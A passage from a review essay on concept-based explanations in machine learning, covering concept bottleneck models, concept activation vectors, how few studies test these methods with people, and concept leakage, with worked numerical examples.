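# Do concept-based explanations improve debugging, transparency and fairness in practice?

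## What a concept layer is and what is claimed for it

Concept-based explanation is a branch of interpretable machine learning that describes a model's decisions in terms of concepts. A concept is a property of the input that a person can name and check, such as a striped chest on a bird or streaks on a patch of skin. An ordinary image classifier turns pixels into a label through millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it labeled one photograph "melanoma" and not the next. Some researchers build models that have to pass every prediction through a list of concepts, while others search for concepts in the internal activity of a finished model.

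The idea predates today's neural networks. Around 2009, researchers were already using hand-picked attributes to recognize faces and identify animals, but networks that predicted labels directly from the input later overtook those systems in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach and gave it its current name. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on these models, including two from 2020 and fifty from 2025. Over 80 percent of the papers deal only with images. Much of the interest comes from medicine and finance. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reports that advocates in these fields hope concepts will make people trust the models more, while researchers keep finding weaknesses in how the models work.

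### From input to concepts to label

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept detector, g, takes an input x and returns a score for each concept. These scores form the concept layer. The label predictor, f, takes the scores and returns the label. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the input can influence the label only through the concept scores. Koh and colleagues built one such model to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and another to tell 200 bird species apart from 112 attributes such as wing color. The label predictor is usually linear. It multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a reader can see from the weights how much each concept counts.

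An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a skin-lesion model has two concepts, streaks and dots, and computes the probability of melanoma as

sigmoid(2 · streaks + 1.5 · dots − 2),

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For one photograph the concept detector returns 0.2 for streaks and 0.9 for dots. The sum is 0.4 + 1.35 − 2 = −0.25, and the sigmoid of that is 0.44, just under one half, so the model labels the lesion benign. A doctor looks at the same photograph and sees streaks plainly. She sets the streaks score to 1. The sum rises to 1.35, the probability to 0.79, and the label changes to melanoma. Nobody has retrained anything. A change of this sort, in which a person overwrites a concept score and the model recomputes its label, is an intervention.

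The example also shows why people expect these models to be easier to repair. The weights were sensible, but the detector had missed something. If both scores had been right but the weight on streaks had been negative, the fault would have been in the label predictor, and a dermatologist could have spotted it without looking at any photographs. Knab and colleagues list this separation of faults as one of the design's main advantages, along with the explanations themselves and the ability to intervene.

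An intervention changes a number inside the model, not anything in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany severe arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score can then improve the predicted grade, even though treating the swelling would not improve the arthritis. The doctor in the example has therefore learned how the model responds to streaks, not how melanoma does. She also has to assume that the streaks score carries information only about streaks. That assumption fails when the score carries other information too, a problem known as leakage.

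There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels while g separately learns to predict them. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores, including its mistakes. In joint training, both learn at once by minimizing the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts, where the developer chooses the number λ.

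The choice affects both accuracy and how much correcting the concepts helps. A small λ lets the concept scores drift toward whatever helps predict the label. In the bird task, the jointly trained model of Koh and colleagues misidentified the species 19.9 percent of the time, compared with about 24 percent for the independent and sequential versions and 17.5 percent for a standard network without concept training. On the knee X-rays, the joint and sequential models had a typical error of 0.418 on a grading scale from 0 to 3, slightly lower than the standard model's 0.441. When the researchers corrected only two of the ten knee concepts, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ set to 0.01, corrections made the predictions slightly worse. The independent model was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections but the most accurate once all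 ten concepts were corrected, presumably because its label predictor had learned from true concept values.

In these founding results for interventions, a program made the "corrections" by replacing the model's concept scores with the dataset's stored concept labels. No radiologist or birdwatcher took part. The researchers had given every bird of a species the attributes that most birds of that species showed, so the bird labels were not specific to each photograph. They call the results optimistic, since real experts make mistakes about concepts, and write that it would take more careful human studies to establish that a radiologist and a model together outperform either alone.

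### Other ways to get concepts

The original kind of concept bottleneck model needs training data in which someone has marked every concept on every example. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that a task with m concepts costs m times as much to annotate. Several of the other methods were developed largely to avoid that cost.

One of them leaves the model alone altogether. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors, which are directions in a finished model's internal activity. To find the direction for "striped", an analyst collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the model, and records the activity at some layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of recordings, and the vector v at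 right angles to its boundary is the concept's direction. The analyst can now ask how the model's score for "zebra" would change if the activity moved a tiny step along v. For an input x this sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

where a(x) is the activity at the chosen layer, h the part of the model that turns this activity into the zebra score, and ∇h the slope of that score. The share of zebra pictures with a positive S is the concept's overall score for the class. Random pictures also yield a direction, though a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard any concept whose score does not differ reliably from 0.5.

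The result is a post-hoc explanation of a model that was not designed to be interpretable. It needs no retraining and works for any concept the analyst can illustrate, but it provides no concept score that the analyst can edit. Koh and colleagues point out that even where such a direction tracks a concept well, it is unclear how to change the model's internal activity so that only that concept changes. In their bird task, concepts were also harder to recover from a standard model, with errors on 9 percent of concept values, compared with 3 percent in the bottleneck models.

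Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, used these directions to build a concept layer. They take a trained network, measure how far its activity points along each concept's direction, and train a new linear label predictor on the measurements. Fifty pairs of example images per concept are enough, and the images can come from a different dataset. With eight dermatological concepts, such as irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil, their skin-lesion model scored 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network, on a scale where 1 means that the model ranks every malignant lesion above every benign one and 0.5 is chance. The drop was larger on a second set of skin images, from 0.821 to 0.736, and on a task with 100 kinds of everyday object, where accuracy fell from 70 to 52 percent. The researchers recover most of these losses by adding a term that lets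 the network's raw activity contribute directly to the label, which raises accuracy on the object task to 68 percent. A person who reads the concept scores then sees only part of the basis for each prediction, because the added term bypasses the concepts.

Another group of methods uses a language model to choose the concepts. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3 with requests such as "List the most important features for recognizing something as a {class}". They removed phrases of more than 30 characters, near-copies of the class names, near-duplicates and concepts that hardly occurred in the training images. They then trained the concept layer to reproduce scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image, and trained a sparse label predictor that uses 25 to 35 concepts per class. On ImageNet, a standard collection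 of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the method produced 4,505 concepts and reached 72 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent for the standard network.

The recipe is still in use. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) gives GPT-4 two of the same prompts. The recipe saves annotation, but no person has confirmed that an image with a high score for "thorns" shows any thorns. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes concept labels from CLIP as noisy and often incomplete. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had already found CLIP less reliable for specialist terms like "blue-whitish veil", which are the terms a dermatologist would want to check.

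Prototype networks explain their classifications with image patches rather than words. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a bird classifier that stores ten patches from training photographs for each species and compares new photographs with them. For a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the network computed a similarity of 3.954 to a stored patch of a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 to one of a Brewer's sparrow's head. A weighted sum of such similarities determines the species, and the explanation is the pair of matching patches. Viewers must work out for themselves whether the patches are alike in the stripe above the eye or the shade of brown, so a prototype becomes a concept in the sense used here only when somebody can say what it stands for.

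Concept methods for language models include sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features for people or other models to name. The bottleneck design is also used with language models. Skirzyński and colleagues count "typed decision models" as concept bottleneck models. In these, a developer writes a fixed list of questions, which serve as the concepts. A language model answers the questions about each input, and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether a software agent may take its next action.

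### Three claims, stated so that they could fail

Papers on these methods tend to describe their benefits in general terms in the opening paragraph. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that their method "enables users to quickly debug and update the model". In *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, Gupta and Narayanan (2024) say that concept-based explanations make it possible to detect spurious correlations and inherent biases. Oikarinen and colleagues cite calibrated trust, a sense of when to rely on a model, as a reason for wanting interpretable models. These claims are hard to test without a stated baseline for comparison.

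For debugging, a testable version of the claim would be that developers who can see and edit a model's concepts find and fix more of its faults than developers who have the usual tools and the same amount of time. The usual tools include looking through misclassified images, comparing accuracy across subgroups, and viewing heat maps of the pixels that mattered. Any benefit has to be weighed against the work of annotating concepts, the hours spent reading concept scores, and whatever accuracy the concept layer loses. Finding and fixing also need separate tests, because someone who has been told which concept is faulty only has to repair it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues distinguish between correcting a single prediction and editing the model so that it behaves differently on every input. The doctor in the invented example corrected a single prediction, so if the detector misses streaks on every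 photograph from a particular camera, the next patient photographed with that camera will still get the same wrong answer.

For transparency, the claim is that *those whom a model assists, and those about whom it decides, understand its decisions better and make better decisions of their own when they see its concepts.* *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) studies people whom a model assists. Participants classified items under one of four conditions. They had no help, saw only the model's label, saw the label with its concepts, or saw the label with concepts that they could change. To isolate what the concepts add, the groups that saw them must be compared with the group that saw only the label, because a comparison with the unaided group would also credit the concepts with the benefit of seeing a fairly accurate model's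 answer.

Skirzyński and colleagues build the same logic into a formula. They define the gain from a concept bottleneck model as its accuracy after human corrections minus the accuracy of an ordinary black-box model. A bottleneck model that starts four points behind therefore needs four points from corrections just to match the black box. For routine work, where the model handles the clear cases and passes on the rest, they also account for human effort by defining the work saved as the share of cases the model settles minus the average share of concepts that people check. If checking a tenth of all concepts raises the share of settled cases from 20 to 40 percent, the work saved rises only from 20 to 30 percent, which is half the apparent improvement.

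Patients and loan applicants are in a different position because they seldom get to change a score. An explanation in concepts could help them say what the decision rested on, notice a mistake in their own file, and contest it. Without one, they might get only the decision, or they might get a few sentences from a doctor or a bank clerk. The concept explanation could easily be more useful than the decision alone but less useful than those few sentences.

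The fairness claim is that *decisions made with a concept-based model treat groups of people more equally than decisions made with an ordinary one.* Kim and colleagues used concept activation vectors for gender and race, among other concepts, to look for biases in two widely used image classifiers. Finding a bias, however, does not remove it. A test of the claim would compare error rates for each group, focusing on the group for which the model works worst. It would compare the concept-based model with the same network without a concept layer, and also with an ordinary network that has had a standard bias correction, because a developer worried about fairness could choose that instead. More equal treatment might come with lower accuracy for everyone else.

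### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers can test any of these claims under more or less realistic conditions. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts such tests into three levels that the field still uses.

The most demanding level, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation, has real users do the real task or a shortened form of it. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with and without the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim want these studies to measure whether people identify errors better, discover new facts or discriminate less, which is close to the claims above. They also ask for a baseline that measures how much an explanation written by another person helps with the same task.

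Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simpler task. The participants can be lay people, who cost less than radiologists and are far more numerous. They might choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. These tasks are not interchangeable, because someone can prefer an explanation and still be unable to predict anything with it. Bogani and colleagues' experiments, in which online participants sorted sparrows and fraudulent emails, belong roughly at this level, although most people also have to identify fraudulent emails in everyday life.

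The remaining level, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. Researchers compute a score, such as the number of concepts that a prediction uses, and treat it as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. This is quick and repeatable, and it avoids the cost and ethics approval of a human study. The interventions of Koh and colleagues belong to this level because they used stored labels in place of a radiologist.

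Knab and colleagues found few user studies of concept bottleneck models. The existing studies often test whether people find the concept names meaningful, but not whether they can use the explanations, and the evidence on debugging often comes from simulated users. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers still judge the models mostly by how accurately they predict concepts and labels. Its own measures also check, for example, whether the evidence for a concept lies in the right part of the image, and whether a concept's score carries more information about the label than the true concept would. A model that fails these checks is unlikely to improve debugging, transparency or fairness. But a computer calculates all of these measures, so passing them does not show that a model helps developers, doctors or patients.

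Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such scores most appropriate for kinds of model already validated in experiments with people, and acceptable when a method is too new for a human study or when a study would be unethical. On their account, a researcher who reports that a new model uses fewer concepts per prediction is relying on someone else having shown that people do better with fewer concepts.

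## Three views of the practical benefit

Researchers disagree about whether studies have shown that concept-based explanations help people, and about whether such evidence is needed. Some expect the benefits to follow from the way a concept layer works. Others answer that the benefits remain unproven because hardly anyone has tested them with people. Researchers who have run such tests tend to report that concepts help under some conditions but not others. One prominent researcher has argued for two of these views.

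### Concept layers deliver by design

Because the label depends only on the concept scores, Koh and colleagues expect people to be able to check and correct the model in terms they already use. They point out that experts in some fields already define their categories through concepts. A radiologist, for example, grades arthritis by looking for bone spurs and a narrowed joint. A concept can also be easier to judge than the label, since almost anyone can see that a bird's wing is red without knowing the species. If the model also predicts most concepts well, a person only has to correct the few it got wrong, and the label predictor then computes the label from the corrected scores.

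The knee X-ray corrections supported that last step, and so did a similar test on the birds. In the bird test, the researchers corrected related concepts together, so one correction set all the wing colors. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several such corrections. The researchers also had reason to hope that a radiologist working with the model could do better than either alone, because most of the knee concept labels came from a single radiologist rather than a panel, and similar networks already match individual radiologists at grading.

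Koh and colleagues tested corrections with a program that replaced the chosen concepts with stored labels, whether the model had them right or wrong. For the knee X-rays, the program replaced concepts in the order that had helped most on a separate set of X-rays. A radiologist, by contrast, would have to spot which score was wrong, know the right value and think the correction worth the time. The experiment measured how well the label predictor uses correct concepts, not how often people supply them.

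Some benefits might not require a person. To test resistance to spurious correlations, Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds, so robins might appear on grass instead. The standard network misidentified 63 percent of the birds, compared with 48 to 50 percent for the bottleneck models. This is probably because many species share each concept. Red wings appear against many backgrounds in training, so the background is a poor guide to wing color. However, the bottleneck models still misidentified about half the birds, and Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment. They would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

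They also found that, on the knee X-rays, a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the examples did as well as the standard network trained on all of them. That could matter where each new example requires an invasive procedure, although someone still has to label the concepts.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues more broadly for models that are interpretable by construction, and against the common practice of training a black box and then explaining it with a second model. She calls a model, such as a short list of if-then rules, interpretable if its form is restricted enough to be useful to someone or to respect what experts know about the domain.

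She first argues that simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. In her own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again brought much larger improvements. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score based on more than 130 factors that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. On data from Broward County, Florida, a three-rule model based on age, sex and past offenses had similar error rates.

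Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such models to exist. If many different models fit the data about equally well, that collection, which she calls the Rashomon set, is likely to include a simple one. This makes it plausible, but not certain, that a given task has an accurate and interpretable model. She acknowledges that finding it can take a lot of computation and expert time.

Rudin's next premise is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it reproduced everything the original model computed, the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in the other 10 percent of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs can misdescribe how the model produces them. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found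 that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, in some more complicated way. Both correlate with race, so race could have helped ProPublica's model predict the scores even if COMPAS never used it.

Rudin argues that an interpretable model leaves developers with one model to troubleshoot, whereas a black box with an explanation leaves them with two. If a model ignores the seriousness of the current crime, a judge who can read the model can see this and allow for it. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, well over half of all forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, whereas a form with three entries is easy to check. An interpretable model also makes bias easier to detect and debate. Rudin supports these points with cases and reasoning rather than with experiments in which people worked with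 both kinds of model.

Rudin's examples are rule lists, point-scoring systems and prototype networks, and her argument applies only partly to concept bottleneck models. It applies well to a linear label predictor, whose weights are the actual computation. But the concept detector is still an ordinary deep network. A radiologist can see that the bone-spur score raised the predicted grade, but not why the network gave the X-ray that score. Rudin's premise about accuracy is also strongest for tables of meaningful features. She says interpretability is much harder to define for images, and some of the image models with concept layers did lose accuracy.

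### The benefits are unproven

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, compare an explanation to a signal, because somebody has to confirm that the recipient received and understood it. Short explanations in plain words may be a sensible start, but people often misread short texts even in their own language. Involving experts in the design isn't enough either, since they can vastly overestimate how well they understand methods they helped to create. The researchers add that a drug company would not sell a drug based only on biological theory and trials in mice. They conclude that anyone who claims a method is explainable needs evidence from people, just as they would need data to support a claim of accuracy.

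To find out how many papers have such evidence, Suh and colleagues spent three months working with a professional librarian on a search of Scopus, a large database of research literature. The search returned 18,254 papers and preprints with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase suggesting human evaluation, such as "user feedback" or "human experiment". Three people scored each of the 253. They excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their method with people in some way. Those 128 are 0.7 percent of the original 18,254. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the search had missed nine out of ten such studies, the share would be only 7 percent.

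Some of the 109 papers without a test justified this with an idea that traces back to Rudin and Koh, that the method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment. The 128 tests were often weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts, and many used college students instead of the doctors or pilots the method was meant for. Many only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse explanation with grammatical mistakes.

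The 0.7 percent is a lower bound, however, and probably a loose one. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed studies that appeared only in the body of a paper. It also required a word like "user" or "human" shortly before a word like "test", "trial" or "interview". The words "study" and "participants" were not on the list, so the search could easily miss an abstract that reported "a user study with 40 participants". It also excluded workshop papers, reviews and papers not in English.

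The 18,254 papers are also a doubtful basis for the percentage, because many may never have claimed a benefit to people. A chemist, for example, might use an explanation method to learn which features of a molecule matter, then check the answer in the lab. Suh and colleagues accept that such work may not need a user study and suppose that it is a small minority, but they did not count it. The percentage does not describe concept-based models in particular, either. The abstract of Koh and colleagues' founding paper contains none of the required terms, so the search would not have found it.

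Researchers who looked at whole papers found higher rates. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22 percent included a user study, and 23 percent of the papers with a user study recruited experts in the relevant field, or about 5 percent of all the papers. A third of all the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, such as individual examples that looked convincing. Evaluation with computed scores became somewhat more common over the period, but the share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20 percent.

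Other counts vary widely with the papers chosen. Nauta and colleagues cite two earlier reviews, where 5 percent of papers in one and 21 percent in the other included any evaluation of their methods, with or without people. Suh and colleagues cite two small reviews. In one, none of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop had tested anything with people. In the other, 17 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning had no user testing.

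The most recent count comes from *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026). Rudin is one of its ten authors, so she both defends interpretable models and criticizes the field for producing methods faster than it tests them. The group examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based explanation was the most common topic, at 31 percent, if sparse autoencoders are included. While 76 percent of the papers demonstrated or discussed a concrete practical effect, only 11 percent included a user study. A language model read the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' in 88 percent of 25 spot checks, so the 11 percent is a rough figure.

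| Count | Papers | Method | Share with human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable AI | Keyword search of titles and abstracts, then three scorers for each of 253 papers | 0.7% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method, 2014–2020 | Researchers reviewed the main text | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 conference papers on explainability, 2023–2024 | A language model answered fixed questions about each paper | 11% |

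The drop from 22 to 11 percent doesn't necessarily mean that practice got worse, because the two groups chose their papers differently. Both also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. Roughly one in ten to one in five papers at the main machine-learning conferences probably test their explanations on people, which is far more than 0.7 percent but still a small minority. The counts support the criticism that the benefits are unproven, but they don't show that the benefits are absent, since an untested method may still work well.

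Practitioners are more positive. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44 percent said the methods had helped significantly, and 32 percent said they had helped moderately. But 44 percent also said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Most respondents had used methods that score input features rather than concepts, and people with good experiences may have been more likely to answer. Earlier research found that some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

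Some of the researchers whom Nauta and colleagues cite criticize user studies too, warning that people favor simple explanations that match their expectations over ones that are truer to the model. This is a good reason not to ask people which explanation they like. It is a weaker objection to studies that measure whether people catch more errors or make better diagnoses, the kind Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend.

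### The benefits are real but conditional

Several groups have now tested concept models with people. Bogani and colleagues report that benefits appear only when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively interact with the model. Other researchers have identified similar conditions using different approaches.

A concept model can only help people with tasks they don't already do easily. Someone who recognizes a robin at a glance gains nothing from a list of its features. Correcting the model's concepts must also matter to someone. Skirzyński and colleagues, who surveyed the datasets used in 123 papers, think concept models are valuable for particular uses, such as supporting an expert's decision. They object that some common test tasks, such as predicting attractiveness from facial features, give nobody a practical reason to correct a concept.

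Correcting a model's concepts improves its predictions only if people judge those concepts better than the model does. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), a skin-disease model scored 22 clinical concepts and got about 91 percent of them right on its test images, which leaves about two wrong scores per image. A dermatologist who wants to improve the prediction has to find those two among the 22. Flipping scores at random would introduce about ten errors for every one it fixed. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the program that replaced concepts could not make them worse.

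Users also differ in how they use the model. Furby and colleagues gave it to 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. In a second study, 104 lay participants played blackjack, most of them with access to concept explanations. Seven of the 12 experts changed at least one concept, as did 23 of the 52 lay participants who were able to. Concept explanations brought people's choices closer to the model's but did not significantly improve people's accuracy. Closer agreement is useful only when the model is right, and some of the trust in it was misplaced. With only 12 experts, the first study could have missed a real improvement.

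How much corrections help also depends on the model's design. When Koh and colleagues replaced the knee model's small neural label predictor with a linear one, corrections helped less, even though the two versions had been similarly accurate beforehand. They could not explain why. If the result holds more widely, the label predictor that is easiest to read may not benefit most from correction, which would complicate the argument from interpretability.

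This position fits the published experiments better than the claim that a concept layer is enough, but it is harder to refute, because someone can always blame an easy task or a vague concept when a study finds no benefit. The tasks in existing studies differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. The conditions would be more convincing if researchers named them in advance and then varied them one at a time.

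### The disputed questions

The argument from design is the view that depends most on concept scores measuring the concepts they are named after, because leakage undermines both interpreting a score and correcting it. Koh and colleagues take high accuracy on unseen examples as a sign that scores and concepts match. They add that this check can fail when those examples contain the same spurious correlations as the training data.

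Concept-based explanations may not help people find faults they did not expect. Rudin describes a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some X-rays and indicated the type of machine. She writes that the problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even an explained one. But a concept layer displays only the concepts on its list, and nobody would have put "portable" on a list of clinical findings. The layer might have blocked the shortcut or let it through under another concept's name. Experiments are needed to find out whether a developer would notice.

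Marking a fault may not repair it. Koh and colleagues left open how a model could learn from corrections to single predictions and avoid similar mistakes later. Removing a faulty concept altogether may also fail, because the model may be able to get the same information from the remaining concepts.

One view judges concept-based explanations by whether they improve people's decisions. Even if correcting concepts improves a model's predictions, this is of little use when people correct the wrong concepts or accept the model's errors because the explanation looks sensible. Sinha and Zhang call concept-based models highly successful in medical diagnosis and financial risk prediction, but in the same summary they call the effectiveness of human interventions an open question.

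*Does bias fall?* Rudin claims that people can more easily detect and debate bias in an interpretable model. The first rule in her three-rule alternative to COMPAS predicts an arrest for any man between 18 and 20, regardless of what he has done. Anyone can read this rule and object to it, unlike a secret score, but until someone changes the rule, the model still treats a 19-year-old man differently from a 19-year-old woman with the same record.

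## Whether concept scores mean what their names say

The claimed benefits for debugging, transparency and fairness all depend on whether a score measures the concept it is named after. A developer who sees a low score for "streaks" and concludes that the detector missed the streaks assumes that the score measures streaks. A patient makes the same assumption when her doctor tells her that the model found streaks on her skin. So does an employer who deletes "gender" from a hiring model's concepts and expects gender to no longer affect the results, though the remaining scores may still contain information about it.

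### A score that carries more than its name

Suppose a model has to tell two bird species apart, and both have striped wings. A perfect score for "striped wings" would be 1 for every bird, which is no help. But the developer has trained both parts of the model jointly, and the detector has come to return 0.6 for species A and 0.9 for species B. The label predictor computes the probability of species B as

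sigmoid(20 · stripes − 15).

A score of 0.6 gives a sum of −3 and a probability of 0.05, while a score of 0.9 gives a sum of 3 and a probability of 0.95. The model names every bird correctly, and its concept accuracy is also perfect because any score above 0.5 counts as "striped". But a reader can't tell from the name "striped wings" that the size of the score separates the species.

Now a birdwatcher sees that all the wings in the photographs are striped and correctly sets every score to 1. The sum becomes 5 for both species, so the model labels every bird as species B with a probability of 0.99. If the species are equally common, accuracy drops from 100 to 50 percent.

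This is an example of leakage, in which a score carries information beyond the concept it is named after and the model uses that information for its prediction. The usual check, measuring concept accuracy on unseen examples, would not reveal it. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) points out that a leaky score cannot be read as the probability that the concept is present, so 0.6 does not mean that the detector is unsure about the stripes. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would solve the problem in this example, but the paper cites earlier work in which some leakage remained with rounded scores, presumably because a pattern of zeros and ones across many concepts can also encode a label.

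*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade, which describes how aggressive the tumor looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts covers that. In training, the tumor-grade score may pick up any hints of spread in the biopsy. If so, a doctor who corrects the grade also unknowingly changes what the model computes about spread.

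### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone has looked at anything, and the mutual information I(a, b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. Concepts-task leakage compares how much the model's score ĉ for concept i reveals about the label with how much the true concept c reveals:

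CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)).

In the invented example, the two species are equally common, so H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept is the same for every bird, so it gives no information about the species. The score determines the species, so it gives the full bit. CTL is therefore 1, the highest possible value.

Interconcept leakage applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. It measures how much more the scores for two concepts reveal about each other than the true concepts do:

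ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

This measure would be high if the score for striped wings also predicted beak color, even though the two are unrelated in real birds. Averaging both measures over the concepts gives one figure per measure for the whole model.

Parisini and colleagues tested whether these figures predict what happens when someone corrects the concepts. They trained models with different amounts of leakage on six synthetic datasets, the bird photographs and a set of skin-lesion images. They then replaced every concept score with its true value and measured how far each model's accuracy fell short of that of a label predictor trained directly on the true concepts. Two models trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes behaved much like the invented example. Before correction, both got every concept and every label right. Afterwards, one matched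 the reference predictor and the other fell 67 percentage points short. The only difference was that the second model's training gave concept errors a tenth of the weight.

Across all the models, more concepts-task leakage tended to go with a larger shortfall. The correlation was 0.72 on the birds, 0.49 on the skin lesions and between 0.54 and 0.84 on the synthetic data. Interconcept leakage usually had a lower correlation with the shortfall, at 0.67 on the birds and 0.41 on the skin lesions. On the skin lesions, the one medical dataset, concepts-task leakage accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall, so the score is a rough guide to how much harm corrections do.

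CTL can also miss leakage. It looks at one concept at a time, so it overlooks information that only a combination of scores reveals. And because it subtracts one quantity from another, a score that has lost some information about its own concept and gained as much about something else can come out at zero. Makonnen and colleagues avoid both problems by asking how much all the scores together add once the true concepts are known:

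I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

One estimate of leakage compares the errors of two classifiers, one trained on the true concepts and the other on the true concepts plus the model's scores. On synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimate mostly rose and fell as it should. But it was sometimes negative, which is impossible for the real quantity, and it depended on the type of classifier.

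Parisini and colleagues also found that putting more weight on concept errors reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Leakage grew when scores could take many values even though the concepts were only present or absent. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

A linear label predictor increased it in seven of nine comparisons when the true relation between concepts and label was nonlinear. A linear predictor cannot express such a relation, so training encodes the missing part in the scores. This might explain why corrections to Koh and colleagues' knee model helped less with a linear label predictor, a result they could not account for. If so, using a linear predictor to make the weights easier to read can make the scores less trustworthy.

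Good results after correction do not prove that a model is free of leakage. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, and a correction switches between one list for "present" and another for "absent". Training includes random corrections of this kind. Parisini and colleagues found that, on the birds dataset and one synthetic dataset, the list that a correct answer selects held more information about the label than the other list. A correction may therefore help because it selects the list with more information about the label, rather than because the model has learned what the concept implies. They found no such effect on three other datasets.

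### Where the evidence for a score comes from

A score can also be misleading without leakage. A detector might output exactly 1 for "red tail" because it has recognized the bird's head, since red tails and heads like that usually appear together. The score would be right on most photographs, but it would not measure the tail.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by changing parts of an image unrelated to the concept. They first used synthetic pictures with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent of one another, so the other positions carried no information about a given shape. They then searched for the change outside a shape's position that moved its score the most. Detectors with seven layers had perfect concept accuracy, yet such changes moved their scores by more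 than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even in the shallower networks, the average change in score was at least 0.4.

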